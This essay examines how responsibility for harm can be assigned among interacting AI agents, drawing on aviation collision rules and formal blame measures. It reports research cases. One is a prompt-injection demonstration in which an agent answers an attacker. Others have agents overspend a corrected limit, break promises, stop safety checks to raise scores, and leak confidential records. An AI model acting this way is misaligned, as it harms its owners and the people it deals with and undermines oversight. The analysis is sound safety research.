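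Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with manslaughter. In September 2007 the court convicted four managers and acquitted the other four. It gave three of the managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth. In a separate case in 2006, a German court held that Germany was legally responsible for Skyguide's actions and owed compensation to the Tupolev's airline. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before the courts resolved the legal questions.

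Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Code7700, a website for pilots, reports in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that ICAO now agrees that TCAS instructions take priority. In 2004 BFU also recommended developing a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not have to rely on a radio call from a busy crew.

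The recommended rule makes an exception for a crew that cannot follow an instruction without endangering the aircraft. Even then, the crew must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The Überlingen collision shows why this prohibition matters. The Boeing reached a descent rate of 1,500 ft/min about 14 seconds after its first instruction, and at that rate it would have been roughly 700 ft lower by the time the flight paths crossed. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both the controller and TCAS and stayed level, the Boeing would have passed well below them.

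## Could such rules govern AI agents that trade, negotiate and write code?

Companies now use AI agents to negotiate prices, answer customers and write software. Most of these agents consist of a large language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, carry it out with software tools, look at the result and plan again. When two agents with different owners interact, a rule that divides responsibility for avoiding harm between them could be as useful as it is for robots.

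*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a purchase that goes wrong. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent in an online marketplace, and maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. In practice, the company can then only turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

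### What the collision rules take for granted

Collision rules such as RSS assume that all parties can measure their situation, agree on when it becomes dangerous, and know the limits of what each can do. They also assume that the parties use the same parameters, have enough time to respond, and can each work out their duties by considering one other party at a time.

A car can measure the distance and speed of the car ahead, but the supplier's agent cannot measure the buyer's spending limit, which is stored in another company's system. Agents may also interpret the same information differently. In another example from Reid and colleagues, two agents share a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. A robot can correct a bad distance measurement as it gets closer,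 but this mistake may go unnoticed until a delivery fails to arrive.

Agents can also get facts wrong as they pass information along within one organisation. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated office workflows with ten language models. In one workflow, information about a requested discount passed through several agents before an email went to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. The error most often began in the status field of the customer database, so a fixed field does not guarantee accurate information.

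An agreed danger threshold is easy to define for money. If *L* is the buyer's limit and *p* is the price, then *h* = *L* − *p* is negative when the agent overspends. Suppose the price is $14,000 and the company corrects the limit from $20,000 to $10,000. Then *h* drops from $6,000 to −$4,000, although neither agent has done anything. A control barrier function limits how fast *h* may fall, but that cannot help when a person can change *h* in one step, so the agent has to check *h* when it commits. Software also has some usable thresholds, because a program can test whether code works. There is no comparable number for a misleading sales pitch or poor legal advice.

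Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but an AI agent's abilities depend on its tools, and it may gain new ones while it is running. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which security researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and respond to an attacker's messages. An owner can set firm limits, for example by giving the agent an account that holds only $10,000, although the agent might still sign a contract for more. The counterpart usually cannot verify such limits, so if it has to assume the worst case, it might have to refuse to deal with the agent at all.

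Common parameters depend on agreement. A marketplace can define what "delivery" or "authorise payment" means, much as a regulator could set the braking limits in RSS. However, if companies buy their agents from different vendors, those vendors may follow incompatible standards.

Agents can complete a deal before any person has looked at it, and neither side can then reverse it alone. But trading agents, unlike airliners, can usually stop. If both do nothing for a day, the deal is only delayed, so a rule can give people time to respond. This would not work for agents that manage a power grid, where doing nothing may cause harm.

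### A rule for the purchase

The following rule is an illustration, not an existing standard. It builds on two controls that Reid and colleagues list: both agents acknowledge the terms before they commit, and a clearance period passes before the deal takes effect.

- Danger condition: the deal is about to become binding, and the buyer's company has not confirmed its agent's authority since the agents settled the final terms.
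- Buyer's duty: the buyer's agent sends the final terms to its company's access-management system, which compares the price with the current limit. If the price is within the limit, the system issues a dated confirmation. Otherwise, the agent withdraws or asks a person to decide.
- Seller's duty: the seller's agent states the item, quantity, price and delivery date as it has recorded them. It ships nothing until it has the confirmation and 24 hours have passed.
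- Backup duty: if no confirmation arrives within an hour, or the two sides' terms differ, the seller's agent puts the order on hold and alerts a named person at the buyer's company. The offer lapses after two days.

Both agents can tell whether a dated confirmation exists, provided the seller can trace it to the right company, but only the buyer's side can see the limit. At a price of $14,000, the system does not issue a confirmation because the current limit is $10,000.

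Ordinary software provides the confirmation because a language model may skip a step. This resembles Hasuo's design, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one. If the buyer's agent could confirm its own authority, it might rely on the old figure of $20,000. The seller's backup duty would not apply, because the paperwork would look correct. The buyer would then be protected only if someone at the company looked at the order during the 24-hour wait.

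The backup duty requires only a pause, so it cannot clash with a late correction the way a ship's turn can. But the seller has to reserve stock during the pause. A buyer could also abuse the 24 hours by placing an order, looking for a better price and then cancelling. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also penalise honest mistakes. The law may give buyers another reason to supervise their agents, since in the United States a principal can be liable for negligent supervision (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*).

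### Who can impose such a rule

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. It can build the rule into its software, test all the agents together and shut any of them down. It could also replace shared duties with a central controller.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree together or take from an intermediary such as a marketplace. The purchase fits this arrangement because the buyer can make its own agent recheck its authority, but only the marketplace can make every supplier's agent wait for a confirmation. The marketplace's terms can commit the companies to shared definitions, joint tests and incident reports, and its software can enforce message formats and clearance periods. Such trade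 is only partly automated so far. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set bounds, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

In open environments, no authority covers both agents. An agent may not know who owns its counterpart, and a counterpart that breaks a promise can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat any counterpart as potentially hostile, which is again the worst-case assumption. A company can give its agent a narrow task and few tools, which limits the harm it can do but also makes it much less useful. Voluntary standards are another option, but they help only when both sides have adopted them. A company may enter this tier without noticing, when customers start sending their own agents to a chat service designed for people.

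Message formats can already assign small duties. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent books a business-class seat from the wrong airport because it assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. A form with required fields would require the chatbot to enter the departure airport and cabin class, and the booking agent to stop and ask if either was blank. The coffee order shows the limit of this method, since every field there was filled in.

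New payment systems make agents easier to recognise. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase. Sellers could use this to decide when to ask for confirmation, but it does not settle who must check the spending limit.

### Do agents leave the work to each other?

When a team of agents divides a job, a harm that falls outside every agent's part may go unaddressed. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by having Anthropic's Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases required treating at least 27 patients in 100. Treatment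 cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average would be at least $1,445, and the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

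Srinivasan and colleagues then used a language model to read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents fail to prevent a harm in a team that they would prevent alone. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the term a formal meaning, in which a procedure allows diffusion if it can leave two agents responsible for the same outcome.

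In this experiment, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with the duty to make the whole system safe and the power to change any file.

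Agents have good reason to stay within their tasks, since unrequested changes can also cause harm. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) suggests a way to limit a backup duty. In its example, a user tells an agent to rescue John. The version the paper calls dutiful helps other victims on the way only if it can still reach John in time. By the same rule, a coding agent could fix a fault in someone else's module only if it can still finish its own work.

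The sepsis result does not hold for every task. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points across models, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Missed checks consistently explained part of that gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models working towards a shared goal, so the results may not hold for agents of rival companies.

A game called the volunteer's dilemma illustrates a further reason for rivals to leave a duty to others. In the version used in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a player who volunteers gets nothing. A player who does not volunteer gets $1 if someone else does, but loses $5 if nobody does. If each player volunteers just often enough that neither choice pays better on average, the chance that nobody volunteers is about 3 per cent with two players and 11 per cent with five. The paper reports that leading language models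 easily break public promises for their own gain, although the rules told them to maximise their payout. A marketplace should therefore not rely on agents' promises alone. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) compared five rules for what happens when three agents together volunteer too little, and argues that such rules, like the choice of model, affect safety.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave AI agents a choice between earning a reward on their own task and paying to check another agent's task for a hidden danger and warn that agent. In one experiment, checking was always worthwhile for the group, but Malenfant varied how much of the benefit went to the agent that checked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share of the benefit was slightly less than the cost of checking, and always checked when its share was slightly more. Anthropic's Fable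 5 checked in 98 per cent of cases where doing so reduced its own payoff.

Yet Fable 5 behaved differently in the full game, where its partner was another model rather than a script. When checking had a moderate cost, it checked only 6 per cent of the time, although the pair would have scored more if both had checked. A model's willingness to do its share in one test may therefore be a poor guide to its willingness in another situation.

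Rewarding good outcomes can also lead agents to stop checking. Malenfant had the model Muse Spark 1.1 rewrite its own instructions to improve the team's score. The success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the model almost stopped checking, because it had found that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, the success rate fell to zero. Agents may therefore have a good safety record even when none of them is checking any more.

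A backup duty is also difficult because an agent may have to act when others insist that nothing is wrong. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, showed models a wrong answer endorsed by simulated colleagues. With two colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100 to 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not swayed. The experiment measured conformity rather than neglect, but an agent that conforms to others' errors would make a poor backup.

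Software can take over some duties from agents. In another workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, an agent passed requests to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. In 70 of 90 runs, confidential information reached someone who had no right to see it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was entitled to see, but it never did. The researchers then automatically attached the requester's permissions to each request, and no information leaked in 20 new runs with one model. This supports having the company's own system, rather than its agent, confirm a spending limit.

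### Harm when every agent complies

Agents can cause harm together even when each stays within its own limits. Ma and colleagues simulated five customer service agents who could each compensate the same customer up to a limit. Together, the agents exceeded the company's cap on the total in 47 of 60 runs. They could look up earlier payments, but when they were under greater pressure to perform, they did so less often and paid more.

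Suppose the cap is $40 and each of five agents pays $10. No single payment or pair of payments looks excessive, but the total is $50. The company could divide the cap as robots divide a permitted closing speed, so that each agent may pay up to $8. This would keep the total within $40 even if the agents did not communicate. But a customer who dealt with only one agent could receive no more than $8, even though the other $32 would go unused. A shared record that blocks any payment larger than what remains of the cap avoids this problem. Such a record is in effect a central controller, which is possible here because one company runs all the agents.

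A market has no such owner. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that look for the cheapest insurance or energy contract among a few sellers. Suppose 10,000 customers use these agents and one energy supplier cuts its price slightly. All 10,000 switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price because of the sudden demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then does the same. Every agent has followed its instructions, and every contract could satisfy the purchase rule. The harm depends on how many agents switch at the same time, which no buyer and seller can observe even by pooling what they know.

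This case is hypothetical, but automated trading systems that didn't use language models contributed to similar instability in the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares.

Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting transaction, and monitoring that pauses trading when too many agents act together. A delay can turn the group's problem into a duty that each agent can fulfil alone. For example, a social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense could allow each agent to switch only on one randomly assigned day a month. About 333 agents would then switch per day, which would give suppliers time to adjust, but customers would wait about two weeks on average for a better price.

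Someone would have to enforce the delay, because an agent that ignored it would get the best prices first. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about shared resources. They cite GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents usually exhausted resources, such as fish stocks, that they could have used sustainably. A company that tells its agents to hold back loses out to companies that do not. A marketplace can impose delays or quotas on its members, but nobody has the authority to do so in an open environment.

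It would also be hard to say which agent caused the instability. If any one of the 10,000 had stayed with its old supplier, the other 9,999 would still have switched.

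## How can one measure how far each agent caused a harm?

By the causal test from the corridor example, an agent caused a harm if the harm would not have happened had that agent acted differently and nothing else changed. This is called the counterfactual test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. It works for two robots, but it implies that none of the 10,000 shopping agents caused the jump in price, since no single agent could have prevented it.

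Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when the agents together did more than enough to cause it, so changing what any one of them did would not have prevented it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, changing any one of those six votes would change the result. But if the winner gets all 11 votes, changing any one vote would not, even though the votes together elected the winner.

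### How far an act was from making the difference

Their solution is to ask how much else would have to change before the agent's act became decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed. The agent's degree of responsibility is then

1/(*k* + 1),

or zero if the act was not a cause at all. At 6–5 nothing else has to change, so *k* = 0 and each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. At 11–0 five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If an energy supplier could absorb 1,000 new customers without raising its price, 8,999 of the 10,000 shopping agents would have to stay put before the last one mattered, and each has a degree of 1/9,000.

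These numbers are not shares of a total, since in a 6–5 vote each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Imagining changes to what happened can also implicate the wrong agent. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Under the simple test, Suzy did not cause the bottle to break, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Imagining that Billy did not throw makes Suzy's throw decisive, which is the right answer, but imagining that Suzy did not throw makes Billy's decisive too, even though his rock never touched the bottle.

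Chockler and Halpern therefore add a condition. After the imagined change, the agent's act must still produce the outcome even if we hold any of the events in between as they really were. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed that Billy's rock hit nothing, the bottle survives, so Billy's degree of responsibility is zero. This works only if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. A model that includes only who threw gives each child 1/2. An investigator who knows what two AI agents decided, but not whose action took effect first, could give only that cruder answer.

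An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on what the other agents could have done, even if its own action stays the same. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, where 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only discharge everything or nothing, the smaller one is not a cause. If the larger polluter could have discharged just 4 units, the smaller one's 13 would then have been decisive, so its degree of responsibility rises to 1/2.

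The formula also doesn't account for the size of each person's contribution. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2, but their formula gives 1, since the porch would have held if either had stayed away. They suggest weighting each act by its size, but this gives the two people different degrees only if each load alone would have collapsed the porch. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, for example, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

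Halpern later called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and listed alternatives. One is 1/2^*k*, which would give each voter in an 11–0 vote a degree of 1/32. Some experiments suggest that people judge responsibility by roughly counting changes, though later ones indicate that people also consider how many ways the act could become decisive.

### Causes that deserve little blame

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, which the agent may have been unable to foresee. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected given its beliefs before it acted. This is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave each situation.

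In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of responsibility is 1. If the doctor thought the drug had a one in a hundred chance of killing the patient, the degree of blame is 0.01. A lawyer might reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. If the doctor would then have put the risk at 60 per cent, the degree of blame is 0.6.

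The definition doesn't specify which beliefs to use. According to Halpern, different legal theories have used what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed, and what it believes afterwards. For example, the buyer's agent that overspent because it relied on an old limit has a blame of 0 given the beliefs it had before acting, but a blame of 1 given the beliefs it would have had if it had checked the limit again.

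An agent can also deserve some blame for a harm it did not cause. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Harms for which no single agent answers

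Measures of blame that depend on agents' beliefs can also assign almost none when many agents act together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if ten or more people overfish. Each fisherman correctly believes that at least ten others will overfish and that holding back would achieve nothing, so he overfishes too. An earlier measure, based on how much a person believed they could reduce the chance of the harm, gives each of them almost no blame. The degree of responsibility does little better. It gives each fisherman 1/91, because 90 others would have to hold back before his own choice made a difference.

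Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. They take the amount by which the group could have reduced the probability of the harm by coordinating, and scale it down according to the cost:

group blame = (reduction in probability) × (1 − extra cost/*N*),

where *N* sets how heavily cost counts. If the group had several options, the one that gives the highest figure counts. Suppose an agreement would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 95 to 15 per cent. With *N* = 100 and an extra cost of 20, the group's blame is 0.64. If the fishermen shared no language and the extra cost was 95, it would be 0.04. Estimating that cost is difficult in practice, as they acknowledge. They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in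 Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same device for two cars that crash on snow after neither brakes. The car that was more likely to have been able to stop gets 0.64 and the other 0.24.

Some researchers use a stricter test, like the one in the matching pennies example. An agent passes only if it could have ruled out the harm by itself. A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and no agent passes. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with two factories that can each dump their stored pollutant into a river, where 15 kg kills the fish. The table shows what happens if both dump everything at the same time, and includes the degree of responsibility for comparison.

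| Stored by A and B | Who could have guaranteed the fish's survival | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | A | A: 1, B: 0 |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | Both | 1 each |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | Neither | 1/2 each |

The gap is in the last row, where the harm is overdetermined. The graded measure still gives each factory something to answer for.

A fixed order of decisions can narrow the gap. If B decides after A and sees that A has held back, B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it dumps. Jiang and Naumov point out that give-way signs set such an order for drivers. But if A dumps first, the fish die whatever B does, and again neither factory is responsible. Jiang and Naumov then hold A responsible for the gap itself, because by holding back A would have ensured that someone was answerable for any harm. They prove that if each agent acts once in a fixed order,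 repeating this step always leads to a responsible agent, in no more steps than there are agents.

Having agents decide in order does not always ensure that one of them is responsible for a harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* gives the example of a prisoner who is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life by agreeing, so neither is responsible for the execution. By Jiang and Naumov's extra step, however, the board is responsible for this gap in responsibility.

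The strict test can also single out an agent that did nothing wrong. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a heavy lorry runs into the car from behind. By then the lorry could not have stopped in time, so only the car's driver could have guaranteed avoiding a collision, and only that driver is responsible under the test. Under RSS, responsibility would depend on whether the lorry had been following too closely. The strict test, as applied here, starts when the light changes and leaves out how the lorry came to be so close.

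### How far one agent limits another

All these measures start from a particular outcome. On a road or in a crowd, an agent can force others to give way without any crash, and it cannot opt out, since standing still also affects others. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure instead how far one agent's action reduces another's options. They compare the action with an expected one, meaning what the agent was supposed to do in that situation. The score of agent A with respect to agent B is

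(*n*ₑ − *n*ₐ)/*n*ₑ,

where *n*ₑ is the number of moves B could make without a collision if A had done what was expected, and *n*ₐ is the number B can make given what A actually did. The other agents' actions are the same in both counts.

If B would have had 10 safe moves and A's action leaves B with 6, A's score is 0.4. If A's action instead leaves B with 12, the score is −0.2. A positive score means that A was assertive towards B, and a negative score means that A was courteous. Scores are limited to the range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that A left B with no safe move. A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

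In the original simulations, agents on a grid could stay still or move up to four cells in any of four directions, giving 17 possible moves. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, extended the measure to continuous motion by comparing ranges of possible accelerations. With constant speed and direction as the expected action, a robot that cut across a pedestrian's path scored 0.3, and the pedestrian, who slowed down for it, scored −0.1.

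The measure can give an agent a higher score for slowing down than for speeding up, although people tend to blame whoever speeds up. When two agents' paths crossed, one that slowed down scored 0.1 because it stayed in the other's way for longer. If it accelerated and cleared the crossing, it scored −0.2. Scores are also higher in confined spaces, where there are fewer safe moves to begin with. Taking away two of another agent's safe moves scores 0.2 if it had ten, but 0.5 if it had four.

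A positive score does not show that A caused a particular crash, since B may still have had safe moves and not taken them. The measure also leaves out what the agents knew and anything that happened earlier. George and colleagues see it as a starting point for judging blame, with an investigator adding evidence about knowledge and motives.

### When two agents block the same moves

This measure also fails when harm is overdetermined. Suppose that B would have 10 safe moves, but A and C each block the same four. If only A had acted as expected, C would still have blocked all four, leaving B with 6 safe moves, so A scores zero. C scores zero for the same reason. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore switches the whole group to its expected actions at once. B then has 10 safe moves instead of 6, so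 the pair scores 0.4.

They distinguish four types of influence on an agent such as B:

- Solo influence: an agent has a positive score by itself.
- Coupled influence: each member of a group scores zero but the group scores above zero, like A and C.
- Mediated influence: an agent scores zero alone but adds to the score of others. If A blocks four moves and D blocks two of the same four, A scores 0.25 alone and D scores zero, but together they score 0.4.
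- Mediated coupled influence: a group adds to the score of others, but none of its members does so alone. If A blocks six moves, and C and D each block the same two of those six, C and D make a difference only when all three are taken together.

George and colleagues use an algorithm that ranks the influential agents in tiers, rather than blaming nobody or blaming everyone nearby, including agents that made no difference. It first excludes agents with negative scores. The top tier consists of agents with solo influence and the smallest groups with coupled influence. The algorithm then supposes that every agent in that tier had done what was expected, and puts any agents or small groups that would now make a difference in the next tier. It repeats this until it finds no more. An agent that blocks some moves alone therefore ranks equally with a pair that blocks other moves together, even if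 one effect is much larger.

The first test of the group measure involved a robot that crossed the paths of seven pedestrians and hit four of them. Individual scores showed the robot being assertive towards only three pedestrians, who included just two of the four it hit. For each of the other two, another pedestrian was blocking the same moves that the robot was blocking. The group measure showed that the robot had influenced all seven pedestrians. Across all eight agents, it found 14 influences that the individual scores had missed.

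Three randomised scenarios at a junction followed, each with eight agents and 250 cases. In the aggressive scenario, agents started in random places and pushed across the junction. In the directed one, they started on the left and crossed gently to the right. In the random one, they started in the same places as in the directed scenario but moved in any direction. The aggressive scenario had the most additional influential agents by the group measure, and the random one had the fewest. There were fewer such agents when the others were further away, though some remained at larger distances in the aggressive scenario.

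It makes sense that individual scores miss more when agents crowd each other. But the aggressive scenario also had different starting positions, so the results do not show how much of the difference aggression caused. None of the simulated agents reacted to the others or learned, which George and colleagues say limits how far the results apply to real traffic.

### Who chooses the expected action?

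An agent that takes the expected action scores zero towards everyone else, so whoever chooses the expected action decides what counts as blameless. In an example from George and colleagues, an agent on a narrow lane moves one cell towards a second agent, leaving it five safe moves. If the first agent was expected to stand still, which would have left six safe moves, its score is 0.17 and the move counts as assertive. If it was expected to move two cells, which would have left only four, its score is −0.25 and the same move counts as courteous.

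In the simulations of groups, every agent was expected to stand still. That norm may be reasonable for a shopper looking at supermarket shelves, but it would be strange for a car on a motorway. George and colleagues require that no agents would collide if all of them followed the norms, but many sets of norms meet this condition. They mention the proper responses in RSS as one option. A car that gave others more room than RSS requires would then get a negative score, whereas RSS itself only records whether a car complied. In their later paper, George and colleagues call designing acceptable norms an open challenge that needs several disciplines and public participation.

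Measuring the degree of responsibility also requires norms. If a patient stays ill because none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats them, every doctor is a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Halpern considers only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. Doctors do not normally treat other doctors' patients, so this rule excludes the 99 who were not assigned to the patient. But Halpern warns that someone could clear any agent by declaring the relevant alternatives too abnormal to consider. Halpern looks to the law for independent standards, such as legislation, the terms of a contract, and what a reasonable person would have done.

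For AI agents, the norm can be the shares of responsibility that a rule assigns in advance. Under the purchase rule in the previous section, the seller's agent is supposed to wait for a dated confirmation. If it ships early and the deal goes wrong, the early shipment is the departure from the norm to examine. In an open environment with no agreed rule, each owner can choose a norm by which its own agent did what was expected, so two owners can calculate opposite results from the same events.

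## Can blame be divided so that it adds up and rewards care?

Suppose a payment agent, A, pays a fake invoice for $12,000. Two monitoring agents, B and C, should have sent A an alert, but neither did. A also never reads its alerts. Avoiding the loss would have required at least one monitor to send an alert and A to read it.

An insurer that wants to recover the $12,000 from the agents' owners would get little help from the degree of responsibility. Each agent has a degree of 1/2, because one other agent had to change before its own behaviour could decide the outcome. If the insurer charged each owner half the loss, it would collect $18,000 instead of the $12,000 it needs. It would also charge all three the same, although avoiding the loss required a change by A but only one of B and C.

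### Two ways to divide one loss

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both begin with the same question about every possible group of agents. How much of the loss could the group have avoided if its members had acted as well as possible and everyone else had behaved as they did? Call this amount *v*(*S*) for a group *S*. Here it is $12,000 for any group that contains A and at least one monitor, and zero for every other group. The blame of agent *i* is then

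the sum of *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

over every group *S* of the other agents, including the empty group. The two methods differ only in the weights *w*(*S*).

To calculate the Shapley value, we imagine the agents correcting their behaviour one at a time and average each agent's effect on the loss over all possible orders. Three agents have six possible orders. Agent B's correction prevents the loss only in the order A, B, C, and C's only in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, A's correction prevents it. The Shapley value is therefore $8,000 for A and $2,000 for each monitor. These shares must sum to $12,000 because, in each order, the whole loss is assigned to exactly one agent.

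The Banzhaf index does not use the orders and weights every group of other agents equally. A could join nobody, B, C or both, and it makes a difference in three of these four cases, so its blame is $9,000. Each monitor makes a difference only when it joins A alone, so its blame is $3,000. The total is $15,000, more than the loss. If all three agents had needed to change, each would get $3,000, and the total would be $9,000, less than the loss. With two agents, the methods always agree.

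Friedenberg and Halpern chose the Shapley value to divide a group's blame because it is the only method that distributes the whole total, treats equal contributors equally and never gives an agent less blame for contributing more. The insurer could scale the Banzhaf figures down to $7,200, $2,400 and $2,400. But since only the Shapley value has all three properties, there must be another case where the scaled figures give an agent less blame for contributing more.

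Both methods require working out *v* for every group, and ten agents form 1,024 groups. For language-model agents, the groups may not have a clear meaning. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that keeping or removing some agents does not fully define the alternative, because agents reuse and transform each other's messages. It is easy to say what would have happened if A had read its alerts, but much harder to say what a team's report would have contained without one of its writers.

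### When better work brings more blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied agents that share a task lasting many steps. The loss is the gap between the best result they could have achieved and the result of their actual behaviour. They list properties that a good division should have:

- Validity: the total blame never exceeds the loss.
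- Efficiency: the total blame equals the loss.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the loss it could have avoided by itself.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that never makes a difference gets no blame.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group, and does not fall when it adds more.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame does not rise when it switches to behaviour with an equal or better result, while the others behave as before.

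There is a proof that no method of dividing blame can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. The Shapley value has the first three, so it cannot always reward better performance.

The proof uses a small game, which we can picture as two agents, D and E, that can each do nothing, make a partial repair or make a full repair. They earn 0 if both do nothing, 0.9 if either makes a partial repair, whatever the other does, and 2 otherwise. If both do nothing, they lose 2 compared with the best result. Either could have avoided the whole loss by making a full repair, so each gets a blame of 1. If D makes a partial repair instead, the loss falls to 1.1. E can no longer change the result, so E gets no blame and D's blame rises to 1.1, even though D improved the result.

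This has some logic, since D's partial repair prevented E from making a full one. But an agent that wanted to keep its blame low would do nothing, and the team would lose more.

Triantafyllou and colleagues consider three other methods. Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame for whatever loss it could have avoided by itself. This always rewards better performance, but when D and E both do nothing, each gets a blame of 2, so the total blame is twice the loss. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have avoided. Neither method assigns any blame for the fake invoice, because no agent could have stopped the payment alone.

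Their own method, average participation, takes the harm each possible group could have avoided and divides it equally among the members that make a difference to at least one group. It then averages over all the groups. For the fake invoice, three of the seven possible groups could have avoided the loss, so the total blame is less than half of the loss.

| Method | Blame of A | Blame of B and C, each | Total | Can better performance raise an agent's blame? |
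|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $8,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Banzhaf index | $9,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Marginal contribution | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Average participation | $2,286 | $1,429 | $5,143 | Sometimes |

Under average participation, D's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when it makes the partial repair. However, the method guarantees a fall only if the same agents still matter after the change, and here E stops mattering. If the partial repair had earned 0.1 instead of 0.9, D's blame would have risen to 1.27.

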